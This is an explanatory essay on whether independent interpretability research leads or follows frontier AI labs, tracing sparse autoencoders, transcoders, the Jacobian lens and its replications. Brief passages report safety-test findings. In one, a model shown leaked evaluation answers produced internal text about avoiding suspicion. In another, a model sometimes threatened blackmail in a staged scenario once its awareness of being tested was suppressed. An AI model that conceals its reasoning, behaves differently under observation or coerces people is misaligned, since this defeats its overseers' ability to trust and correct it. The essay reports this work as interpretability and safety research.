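# Whether independent interpretability research leads or follows frontier AI labs

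## What would count as leading or following in interpretability research?

Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose how a network learns, but nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows. Those rules are spread across billions of numbers, called parameters, and working out what they do is a scientific problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Many researchers in the field hope to make AI safer. A model can behave well in a test only because something in the prompt marks it as a test, and inspecting the model's internals provides a separate source of evidence.

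The few companies that train the most capable models, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They have their own interpretability teams, while volunteers, academics, non-profits and small companies work on the same problems from outside. Informed people disagree about which side sets the direction, partly because they mean different things by "leading" and partly because they draw the boundary between the two sides differently.

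### The basic concepts

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations. Each number comes from a unit called a neuron. Some neurons stand for one concept, but others respond to several unrelated ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in an image classifier that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no visual property in common that would explain the combination. They call such neurons polysemantic and point out that they badly complicate analysis. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that one link amounts to 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

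An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts: cat, car and leg. The two activations define a plane, and each concept can be an arrow from the origin, with the arrows 120 degrees apart: cat at (1, 0), car at (−0.5, 0.87) and leg at (−0.5, −0.87). Each arrow is a feature, a direction in the space of activations that stands for one understandable concept. Multiplying each activation by the arrow's matching coordinate and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the feature is present. If the image contains only a cat, the activations are (1, 0). Cat then scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, so a network that sets negative scores to zero (ReLU) recovers "cat" exactly. If a cat and a car appear together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and cat and car each score only 0.5. The overlap therefore does no harm when the concepts appear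 one at a time, but causes interference when they appear together. The second neuron's activation also changes for both cars and legs, which makes it confusing to anyone who studies it alone.

Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced this effect in tiny networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then rebuilds the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the columns of W correspond to the arrows above and b is an adjustable offset. In one experiment, they gave the network five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it stored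 additional ones by overlapping them. A version without the ReLU never did this.

Language models have a further part that matters here. They are transformers, networks that process text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token position they keep a running vector known as the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

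Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP, a block of ordinary neurons, transforms the information at a single position. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting representation and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers can separate that sum into its terms.

Four tools recur in the disputes over who led. An example from Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* helps to tell them apart. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, and then arrives at Austin.

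- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in which "Texas" might be one entry.
- A transcoder is a sparse network that researchers train to imitate what a layer computes, so that they can follow the link from the "Dallas" feature to the "Texas" feature.
- A lens translates activations in the middle of the model into words the model may be about to use, and might bring up "Texas" before "Austin" appears.
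- A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change what the model does, for instance to push it towards a different state.

### How the field grew

People had been visualising the internals of image networks for years before 2020, and academics who studied language models had their own tradition, but the name "mechanistic interpretability" came from a lab. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces it to Chris Olah and the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. Olah, Amodei and others then left OpenAI for the newly founded Anthropic, where the interpretability work turned from images to language. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Lee Sharkey, 2025) divides the history into two waves. Until about 2021, showing that a network had understandable internal structure was a contribution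 in itself. From 2022, researchers focused on superposition and how to undo it, and by 2024 they were using SAEs to extract features from models with billions of parameters. Sharkey thinks this second wave reached a crisis in 2025 as unsolved problems with SAEs accumulated. Over the same years, the community outside the labs grew quickly, first on forums and chat servers and later at academic conferences.

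### Who counts as independent

The simplest definition of independent work is work by people not employed by a frontier lab. They include unaffiliated volunteers who post results on forums, university academics, doctoral students, and staff at non-profits and start-ups. Among the non-profits, EleutherAI grew out of a volunteer chat group and trains and releases open models. Saphra and Wiegreffe record that in 2024 it was releasing SAEs for every layer of Llama 3 8B, a model that anyone can download. Transluce, another non-profit, builds public tools for inspecting AI systems. Start-ups such as Goodfire do interpretability research as a business. Amodei writes that Anthropic is investing in interpretability start-ups, so a researcher at such a company could meet this definition while working for a firm that a lab partly owns.

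Fellows are the hardest group to classify. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, some of whom work at frontier labs. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe it as a key entry point since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. Other fellows receive stipends directly from a lab.

Whether a lab followed outside research can depend on whether fellows count as independent, as in a case from Benjamin Sturgeon's *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* (2026). A December 2025 paper described activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Sturgeon says the work was done at MATS, with Owain Evans, a researcher outside the labs, as mentor. Within months Anthropic was using a related method, activation verbalizers, in its safety report on the model Claude Mythos. When the model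 came across leaked answers to its own evaluation, the verbalizers produced text about avoiding suspicion that appeared nowhere in the model's written reasoning, though Sturgeon warns that verbalizers can also make things up. If MATS fellows count as independent, this is a striking case of a lab taking up an outside idea. Otherwise, the credit depends on who mentored each author, who paid the stipends and who later hired the fellows. Sturgeon adds that many people in this circle went on to collaborate with labs or join them.

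Crossings between labs and outside institutions are just as common in the other direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* lists both Anthropic and Harvard as affiliations, and the survey by Barez and colleagues has one author who lists both MIT and Anthropic. Although Olah and colleagues were all at OpenAI when they did the Circuits work, they invited readers to join an open collaboration on a public chat server.

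How we define "independent" affects whether outside research appears to lead or follow. A strict rule that excludes anyone with a lab mentor, co-author or funder leaves out some of the most influential outside work and makes outsiders look like followers almost by definition. A loose rule can overstate how much outsiders lead, because it credits them with projects that lab staff may have proposed. It is safer to record employer, mentor and funder separately for each case and check whether the conclusion holds under different rules.

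### Three positions on who leads

On one view, outsiders mostly replicate, extend and popularise what the labs have started. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are writing about the history of the term "mechanistic interpretability" (MI), supply good evidence for this. They write that "Work from Anthropic often becomes an MI focus" and list eleven papers and releases that followed Anthropic's 2023 results on SAEs. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also fits the pattern. It applies Anthropic's published method for tracing a model's steps with transcoders to GPT-2 Small, an old and freely available model, on the task of completing a comparison between numbers.

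Neither example is entirely one-sided. At least five of the eleven follow-ups came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so labs were also following Anthropic. Goodfire checked the method, which came from a lab, against a 2023 analysis of the same task by academic and non-profit researchers. It found some of the structure they had described, some differences, and unexpected features for odd and even numbers.

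The opposing view is that outsiders have opened research directions that the labs then adopted. Sturgeon argues that the most effective outside work exposed a problem the labs could not ignore, and the labs then put their own resources into it. Besides activation oracles, Sturgeon cites Evans's part in discovering emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave much more widely. That discovery prompted further work on how to prevent the effect. The argument is plausible, and it shows that outsiders can open a direction. But it rests largely on the record of one unusually successful group, and a list of successes cannot show how often outsiders do this.

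Some of the people closest to the work take a third position, that influence runs both ways. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says that the company discovered the usefulness of SAEs "in parallel with others". Sharkey's account of the field's crisis began as a talk at Google DeepMind. Potts (2025) reports in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that Goodfire and Anthropic jointly organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the next five years of the field. These examples show contact, but they don't establish influence. The claim that influence runs both ways is also almost impossible to refute unless its defenders can specify what passed in each direction and when.

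### Question, method and result

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three achievements that different groups can reach first: posing the question, finding a method that works, and producing the result that convinces everyone else.

Superposition illustrates the difference. Amodei credits the basic idea to Arora and colleagues in 2016, and traces it further back to the mathematics of compressed sensing. Sharkey thinks that Gabriel Goh was perhaps the first to write about the hypothesis, also in 2016, and that Olah and colleagues were probably the first to propose, in 2018, that it explains why neurons have several meanings. That puzzle is older still, since *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 paper in which Szegedy and colleagues found individual neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of them. Elhage and colleagues say that superposition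 "isn't a novel idea", but claim that their 2022 paper directly demonstrates that it occurs and offers a theory of when and why. After that demonstration, the search for a practical remedy grew rapidly.

Anthropic produced the convincing result on superposition but did not originate the idea. Researchers then turned to sparse dictionary learning, a method from neuroscience and signal processing, and groups inside and outside the frontier labs applied it to language models at around the same time. Reporting only one of these facts can make either side look like the leader.

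Labs sometimes produce convincing results first because they have more computing power. In a comment on *EIS XIII*, Stephen Casper's critical review of Anthropic's 2024 work extracting features from a commercial model, a reader observed that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests but "can't run the scaling experiment". The superposition paper, however, needed little computing power. Its basic experiments used networks of a few dozen units at most, and anyone could reproduce several of its figures with a public notebook. An outsider with a laptop could have done that work, which suggests that Anthropic's advantage there lay in choosing the problem and giving people time for it.

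### Four checks

Four kinds of evidence can help show whether one side led the other in a given case, though each can mislead: publication dates, who credited whom, whether the other side's work changed, and how likely that change was to happen anyway.

Publication dates are the easiest evidence to establish. An idea cannot have influenced work that was published before it, unless the idea circulated privately first, as many in this field did. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 most mechanistic work appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and that some researchers opposed publication for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. Labs hold back even more. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability team shares minor findings that it is "unlikely to ever write a paper" about, and presumably other findings are never shared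 at all. Because labs withhold more, publication dates will tend to overstate how often outsiders came first. The dates themselves can also be uncertain. One of the main outside papers on SAEs is dated 2023 in Sharkey's history but 2024, the year of its conference version, in the survey by Barez and colleagues. The later date would wrongly place it after Anthropic's 2023 paper. The Circuits thread was a living document, and Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) warn in *Thread* that its list of authors may grow.

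Credit is better evidence, particularly when a lab acknowledges an outside group it could easily have left out. But citation customs differ. Academics who study language models have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent older tools without citing them. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of activation patching, which involves copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, attributed it to a 2022 paper, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Missing credit therefore does not prove independence, and a citation does not prove influence either, since authors often add references after the work is done, out of courtesy or at a reviewer's request.

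A change in the other side's work is stronger evidence of influence than a citation, because changing plans takes more effort. If a lab moves staff to a problem, builds a method into its safety tests or drops a line of research soon after an outside publication, that is some evidence of influence. But both sides also respond to the same events. When new models begin to show a strange behaviour, everyone with access to them may start to study it within weeks, and whoever publishes first will seem to have led the rest. Labs may also adopt an outside idea in internal tools without announcing it, which leaves no public record of the influence.

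The remaining question is whether the follower would probably have done the same thing anyway. This comes closest to what people mean by leading, but nobody can observe the answer, so other evidence has to partly substitute for it. If two groups reach a result independently and almost together, neither was indispensable. If an idea was public for years before anyone acted on it, the group that finally did deserves more credit. Announced plans also help. In its 2024 updates, Anthropic said it expected to publish more on some strands of its research within months, so an outside paper on the same topic that spring could hardly have inspired that work.

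Often the evidence still does not show who led and who followed. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks and turned to more immediate safety problems. The team says that others in academia and the safety community helped it reach this conclusion. It also gives its own reasons, including disappointing results from the SAEs it had spent much of 2024 working on, and the arrival of models whose behaviour offered better problems to study. Either set of reasons might have been enough, and the team does not say what it would have chosen without the outside arguments.

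## How much outside work begins from a lab's published result?

Outsiders are most clearly following a lab when they run its new method on their own models within days of publication. The best recent example is Anthropic's Jacobian lens, released in July 2026. Most of the later work is dated or cites what it built on, so we can see what outsiders took from Anthropic and what they contributed in return.

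### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the method on July 6. The paper has sixteen authors and lists Anthropic as the only affiliation.

Reading words from activations is easy at the final layer because every language model has an unembedding matrix, W_U, that converts the final residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U to earlier layers. This works only to the extent that those layers use the same coordinates as the last one, so Gurnee and colleagues add a translation step.

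They start from what would happen at the final layer if an activation in the middle changed very slightly. The answer is a table of rates of change called a Jacobian. Each entry gives how fast one number in the final vector moves when one number in the middle vector moves. A concept may affect words that the model produces much later, so they measure the effect on the same position and on every later one. They then average over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

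J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and then treat the result as if it came from the final layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The norm step is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the readout.

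Suppose a model's residual stream has only two numbers. The model stores "spider" as (1, 0) in a middle layer but as (0, 1) at the end, where (1, 0) means "web". The logit lens therefore reads the middle activation as "web". The averaged Jacobian for this model swaps the two coordinates, which translates (1, 0) into (0, 1) and gives the readout "spider".

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with its particular use of that concept in that prompt. Averaging over many contexts leaves mostly the general tendency.

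*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper, reports that when Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" at middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, which suggests that all four computations read from one shared representation.

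The lens picks out a set of patterns that Anthropic calls the J-space. At any moment it contains only some dozens of concepts, and it makes up under 10% of the activity inside the model. When the researchers removed it, Claude still wrote fluently but could do almost no multi-step reasoning. Anthropic compares the J-space to the "global workspace" that one neuroscience theory proposes for the brain, a small shared channel whose contents many specialised systems can use.

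The lens is also useful in safety testing. In a staged scenario that tempts Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens's readout before the model had written anything. With those directions switched off, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, which it never did with them on.

Some of the ideas behind the work came from outside Anthropic. The workspace theory comes from academic neuroscience, and Gurnee and colleagues describe their method as a refinement of the logit lens. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache also discussed the work with Anthropic before it was published. In commentaries that Anthropic released with the paper, they and their colleagues write that the report was still changing in late May and early June 2026, partly in response to their questions. But Anthropic developed the refined lens and ran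 the experiments that made people want to use it.

### What outsiders did with the lens

The first replication of Anthropic's global workspace paper began before the paper was published. Anthropic sent a draft to Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and asked for a public review. For *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda and two MATS scholars, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built their own lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model. Anthropic describes this as an independent replication. It was independent of Anthropic, but a researcher at another frontier lab led it.

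Nanda concludes that the core claims replicate, though the detailed results are more mixed. The lens showed English intermediate words when the model read other languages, and the correct spellings when it read typos. Attempts to change what the model reported thinking about had a weak positive effect. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda attributes to a weaker model or to mistakes in the replication.

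In the replication, swapping the final answer on two-step factual questions always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate step, whereas in Claude's middle layers swapping the intermediate step had worked much better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If a model stores "France" and "Paris" in related directions, editing one partly edits the other. The replication gives good support to the claim that a lens can read intermediate concepts in another company's model, but weaker support to the stronger claim that the model reasons with those concepts, because the failures came mostly on tests of multi-step reasoning.

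The review also reported a new finding about Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean". These tokens appeared in the readout when the model processed puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. When the team pushed the activations away from those tokens, the model became less likely to identify the ambiguity. For example, given the line that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, it praised eggs as a breakfast instead of explaining the pun. Nanda calls the result preliminary, and the examples were hand-picked. Still, this would have been hard to find with a single-token lens in a model with an English-centred vocabulary.

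Anyone could try the method at once, because Anthropic released its code with the paper and worked with Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring model internals, on a demonstration for open-weights models. *Jacobian Lens*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers ready-made lenses fitted with Anthropic's library. Replication also took little data and compute. Nanda points out that, in Anthropic's own tests, fitting a lens with ten prompts works almost as well as with a thousand. Fitting one for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model took four prompts and about an hour on eight high-end chips.

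Within days Elie Bakouch had compared 38 open models. *J-space, open models* describes six further experiments, which cover how far ahead in the text the effects reach, when the structure forms during training, whether it transfers between models, how it scales, how much it depends on the text used for fitting, and how it looks in models that route each token through only some of their parameters. Bakouch, who claims no expertise in the field, planned the experiments with Fable, a Claude model from Anthropic, the lab whose research Bakouch was extending. Fable then ran them almost autonomously.

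The experiment on reach tested a literal reading of the workspace idea. If the middle layers keep a thought active, a small nudge there should influence the output for longer than a nudge anywhere else. In passages of 128 tokens, this looked partly right. A nudge to the middle layers of a Qwen model had 56% as much effect 96 tokens later as it had 12 tokens later. But only the first few positions in such a short passage have 96 tokens after them, which can bias the figure. In passages of 4,096 tokens, the ratio fell to 26%, and the effect did not level off. Nudges to the earliest layers had the longest-lasting effect.

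This counts against taking "workspace" to mean a store that lasts across many words, but it doesn't contradict Anthropic's main experiments, which concern reasoning within a single pass through the network. Bakouch re-measured the effect in longer passages and showed that the first result was partly an artefact of the window.

Not every attempt worked. In *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a self-described beginner with an Intel Mac compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on two old, small models. The Jacobian lens was worse at recovering the model's own next token at all 11 layers of GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium. It was also worse at anticipating the next five tokens, where its design should have helped. The implementation passed sensible checks, so a simple bug is unlikely.

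The result is narrower than the title suggests. Earlier researchers had found that the logit lens is unusually good on GPT-2, and predicting the next token is a different task from finding an intermediate step like "spider". The result is also weak evidence about models a hundred times larger. But one of the beginner's side tests produced a useful finding. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage when fitting the lens improved the correct token's typical rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408. The fitted lens still lost, but a few bad positions had evidently been corrupting the average.

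### From the R-lens to the J++ lens

The most important outside work started from a limitation in Anthropic's paper. The readouts were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, either because the early layers contained no usable concepts or because the lens failed to detect them.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* supports the second explanation. Its method computes the same average but changes how gradients flow backwards through the network. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique from explainable AI research, which treats some factors, such as the divisor in the normalisation step, as constants during the backward pass. This reduces the error that builds up between the final layer and the early ones, without changing the model's output and with negligible extra computation.

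The gains were often large. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 on the word "sushi", while the original lens showed it at layer 14. In a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" appeared on the word "Jordan" at layer 4 instead of layer 20. On average, the R-lens did better on every model except the smallest of each of the two architectures tested. Its advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

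Finding "Japan" beside "sushi" at layer 2 might show only that the two words go together, not that the model uses the association. The researchers therefore removed the intermediate concept's direction from the activations on 30 two-step questions and measured how much accuracy fell. Removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the original lens's direction on nearly all the models. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the researchers edited only the first half of the layers. Outside researchers thus corrected Anthropic's account of where usable content begins, which had partly reflected the limits of its lens.

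*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the collection of R-lens files for eight models, is on Blank's Hugging Face account, which suggests that the R-lens came from Nanda's MATS scholars, the same circle that had received the advance draft. The scholars were outside Anthropic, but they had a mentor at Google DeepMind and a head start that few others had.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced the J++ lens, a project led by Kola Ayonrinde in the Anthropic Fellows Program, together with Jack Lindsey, the corresponding author of the original paper. It includes the R-lens change to the gradients and addresses the problem of noisy positions found in the GPT-2 experiment. The researchers group similar activations at each layer, fit a separate Jacobian to each group, and then learn how much weight to give each one. The learned weights mostly discard groups that give poor readouts, and a filter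 removes spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original lens directly. Anthropic reports that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor.

Anthropic added the R-lens, an idea from outside the company, to its own version of the method in about three months and credited it explicitly. The R-lens repaired a method that Anthropic had invented, addressing a problem that Anthropic had described, and Anthropic then combined the repair with others. Anthropic led throughout in the sense of setting the agenda, but the outside work also led if leading includes contributing something that changes the other side's work.

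Most of the remaining outside work has stayed closer to the original. *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) uses a published lens for Qwen3-1.7B to turn words into steering vectors on a MacBook. The vectors worked well for simple behaviour, such as answering in capital letters, but were brittle for behaviour that a few words cannot describe. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides lens data for 24 stages of an open model's training, so researchers can study when the structure appears.

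By November 28, less than five months after Anthropic's paper, outsiders had begun to build a small subfield around it. In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) explains a family of lenses and points newcomers to a table for choosing among them and to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for these lenses.

### Replicating attribution graphs

A year earlier, outsiders had responded similarly to attribution graphs, which Anthropic published in 2025. In this method, researchers replace the model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Researchers then graph which features contributed to which others, and to the answer, on a particular prompt.

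Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* was a demanding test, because the company wrote its own code for building the graphs and chose a task whose mechanism was already partly known. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain neurons promote later years and suppress earlier ones, and that the dividing line depends on the starting year. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features and looked for the same behaviour.

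It found features that promote large numbers, as expected, but many of them didn't do the comparison properly. The most influential input to one candidate answer promoted years above about 60 whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 90. Another feature worked only for starting years between 6 and 14 and promoted only answers from about 10 to 30. Either the model does the comparison by combining many partial rules, or the transcoder has divided one rule into pieces that the model doesn't use.

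Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, the one with 1711, which may explain why some were so narrow. The company says the result validates the method's ability to find interesting structure, but notes that transcoders may break a computation down differently from the model. That caveat was more useful than a plain confirmation would have been. A replication on a new task with no known answer would probably have looked like a complete success.

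Other groups needed a shared implementation. Hanna, by then an Anthropic Fellow, and Mateusz Piotrowski, another fellow, worked with Anthropic on an open library called circuit-tracer. Lin (2025) reports in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that Anthropic also spent a lot of time helping other organisations implement the method correctly.

In August 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, published a joint report on the state of the work. Four teams had split the work of building and testing eleven kinds of transcoder, which would have been slow for any one of them. EleutherAI contributed a training library for people with few GPUs. The scale remained modest. The open cross-layer transcoders that Lin lists covered models with one and two billion parameters, and Neuronpedia's users could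 draw graphs for models with at most four billion parameters and prompts of at most 64 tokens.

Even at that size, people could check explanations by intervening on the model's features. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressing the "Texas" features made the model answer Albany, the capital of New York. Suppressing the "capital" features made it answer Texas, and adding a California feature made it answer Sacramento. These results fit the proposed chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and anyone with a browser could repeat the experiment.

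Critics later argued that training cross-layer transcoders rewards unfaithful explanations. Training penalises a transcoder for each active feature, but each feature may write to many layers. Suppose the model works out "Texas" from "Dallas" at layer 5, and "Austin" from "Texas" at layer 10. A faithful transcoder needs two active features, one for each step. But a single feature that fires on "Dallas" at layer 5 could write "Texas" into that layer's output and "Austin" into the output of layer 10. This would reproduce both outputs with half as many active features, so training would push the transcoder towards this solution. The graph would then show Dallas leading directly to Austin, omitting the model's intermediate step through Texas.

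The shortcut would require the transcoder to have a separate feature for each city, such as Houston or San Antonio. How often it is worthwhile therefore depends on the size of the dictionary and on how common each case is in the training text. The Dallas experiment shows that the intermediate step can remain in the graph. However, such interventions are much better at confirming steps that appear in a graph than at revealing missing ones, because researchers can't suppress a feature that is missing. A transcoder whose features write only to their own layer cannot take this particular shortcut, which is a reason to compare several designs, as the four teams did.

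Replication therefore did more than confirm Anthropic's results, but all of it addressed a question and used a method that Anthropic had made prominent.

### Can counting settle it?

These cases show that outsiders follow labs, but not how often. Anyone who starts from a famous lab paper and looks for work that built on it will find some. Saphra and Wiegreffe's list of eleven follow-ups to Anthropic's 2023 results has the same limitation, since it also starts from the lab. No study appears to have measured who leads, for example by sampling outside work and tracing where each project came from.

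Simpler counts would be misleading. For example, the share of papers by affiliation depends on how the counter treats researchers who change affiliation. Piotrowski was an Anthropic Fellow when he worked on circuit-tracer in 2025, and a year later he co-wrote the Jacobian lens paper under Anthropic's name. Hanna's 2023 analysis would count as outside work and his later library might not, although Goodfire used the analysis to check the method that the library implements.

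Citations favour whoever publishes the first version of a method. Every improvement to the Jacobian lens has to cite Anthropic's paper, even if the improvement replaces the original. The R-lens will collect far fewer citations than the method it corrected. An index of journals and conference papers would also miss much of this work, which appeared on forums, personal sites and Anthropic's research pages. Download figures would help, but Hugging Face does not track them for either the ready-made Jacobian lenses or Blank's collection.

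Growth in the number of papers is the least informative measure, because following up on a lab's paper now takes much less work. Bakouch would never have had time for the experiments without an AI agent. Nanda found that a coding agent, given the paper, replicated the lens fairly well, and the beginner who tested GPT-2 used AI to help write all the code. If agents make it easy to repeat and extend any published method, the number of follow-ups will rise quickly after each major lab paper. The share of outside work that follows a lab could then grow even if outsiders produced as many original ideas as before.

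A better measure would randomly sample both outside papers and posts and the labs' publications, and record where each one's question and method came from. Sampling only the outside work would show the labs' influence on outsiders but not the reverse. With both included, the J++ lens would count as a lab project that took part of its method from outside, and the R-lens as an outside project that took its question from a lab.

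## Who came first on sparse autoencoders and transcoders?

Tracing one idea from its first statement to its adoption can sometimes show who leads, which counting papers cannot do. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-documented case in interpretability, because researchers posted interim results and usually said whose work they were building on. Anthropic posed the question, outsiders first published a simple method that worked on artificial data, and both then showed within weeks of each other that it worked on language models. Work on transcoders, which grew out of SAEs, passed between Anthropic and outsiders more than once.

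### The question

Elhage and colleagues published their toy models of superposition in September 2022 and discussed what researchers could do about superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), Anthropic's later paper on SAEs, lists three strategies from that discussion: trying to train models without superposition, searching an ordinary trained model's activations for the overlapping features with dictionary learning, or combining the two.

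The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used dictionary learning in the 1990s to model the visual cortex, and several groups had applied it to language before 2022. One of those groups trained a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer, though Bricken and colleagues note that the dictionary had fewer entries than the residual stream had dimensions. The toy models gave researchers a reason to look for dictionaries with more entries than dimensions, since superposition predicts more features than dimensions.

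### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a vector of activations x into a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the vector. In Anthropic's version:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The columns of W_d are the feature directions, and b_e and b_d are adjustable offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

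loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, is the total strength of the active features, weighted by λ. Every direction must have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths, without making anything sparser.

The arrows for cat, car and leg from the earlier example show why the penalty matters. An image with only a car gives the activations (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains the car arrow rebuilds this vector exactly, with one feature at strength 1. A dictionary of arrows along the neurons' axes also rebuilds it exactly, using (−1, 0) at strength 0.5 and (0, 1) at strength 0.87. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first dictionary and 0.137 for the second, so training favours the dictionary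 whose entry matches the concept.

The penalty also makes SAEs of this kind systematically underestimate how strongly features are present. If the network lowers the car feature's strength from 1 to 0.95, the error rises by only 0.0025 while the penalty falls by 0.005. Later designs tried to correct this underestimation.

### Conjecture's interim report

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, of the AI safety start-up Conjecture, posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in mid-December 2022, three months after the toy models paper. They wanted to know whether an autoencoder with a single hidden layer and an L1 penalty would find the true features or merely some set of directions that gave a low loss.

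Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so they made artificial activations with known features. They drew twice as many random directions as there were dimensions and combined a few of them at a time. To make the data more realistic, they made some features occur more often than others and some tend to occur together. After training, they matched each true direction with the most similar entry in the learned dictionary and averaged the similarities, with 1 being a perfect score.

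The autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely, even when the dictionary had up to eight times as many entries as there were features. The penalty could not be too weak or too strong, but the acceptable range spanned nearly a factor of ten. This surprised the team and a couple of other researchers working on the problem, although mathematicians had already proved that L1 minimisation can recover sparse features.

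The results on a real language model were much less clear. Without known features to compare against, the team relied on indirect signs that had worked on the artificial data. One was agreement between dictionaries, since any two that are large enough should contain the same features. On a small six-layer transformer, dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different ones. Another was dead features, entries that never activate, which had appeared in the artificial tests once a dictionary was larger than necessary. In the transformer, even the largest dictionary had none.

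The team took this as very weak evidence that a model with 256-dimensional vectors might hold more than 100,000 features. At that rate, extracting a large model's features could cost more than training it. They wrote that building models without superposition, another of Anthropic's three strategies, looked increasingly attractive. The report introduced the method that others went on to use, but the team doubted it would scale. In a later review of the report, Sharkey regretted publishing the figure and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had been undertrained.

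Conjecture's work was connected to Anthropic's. Its researchers thanked Trenton Bricken, who later became first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, for comments, and they tested an idea from a 2022 paper of his on another kind of autoencoder. A commenter from Anthropic wrote under the report that researchers there had recently been working on very similar things, also with autoencoders, and had tried them on small networks trained on handwritten digits. Anthropic supported this in its January 2024 update, writing that its research on dictionary learning began with networks that classify digits, proved harder than expected, and then moved to language models.

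### From artificial data to language models

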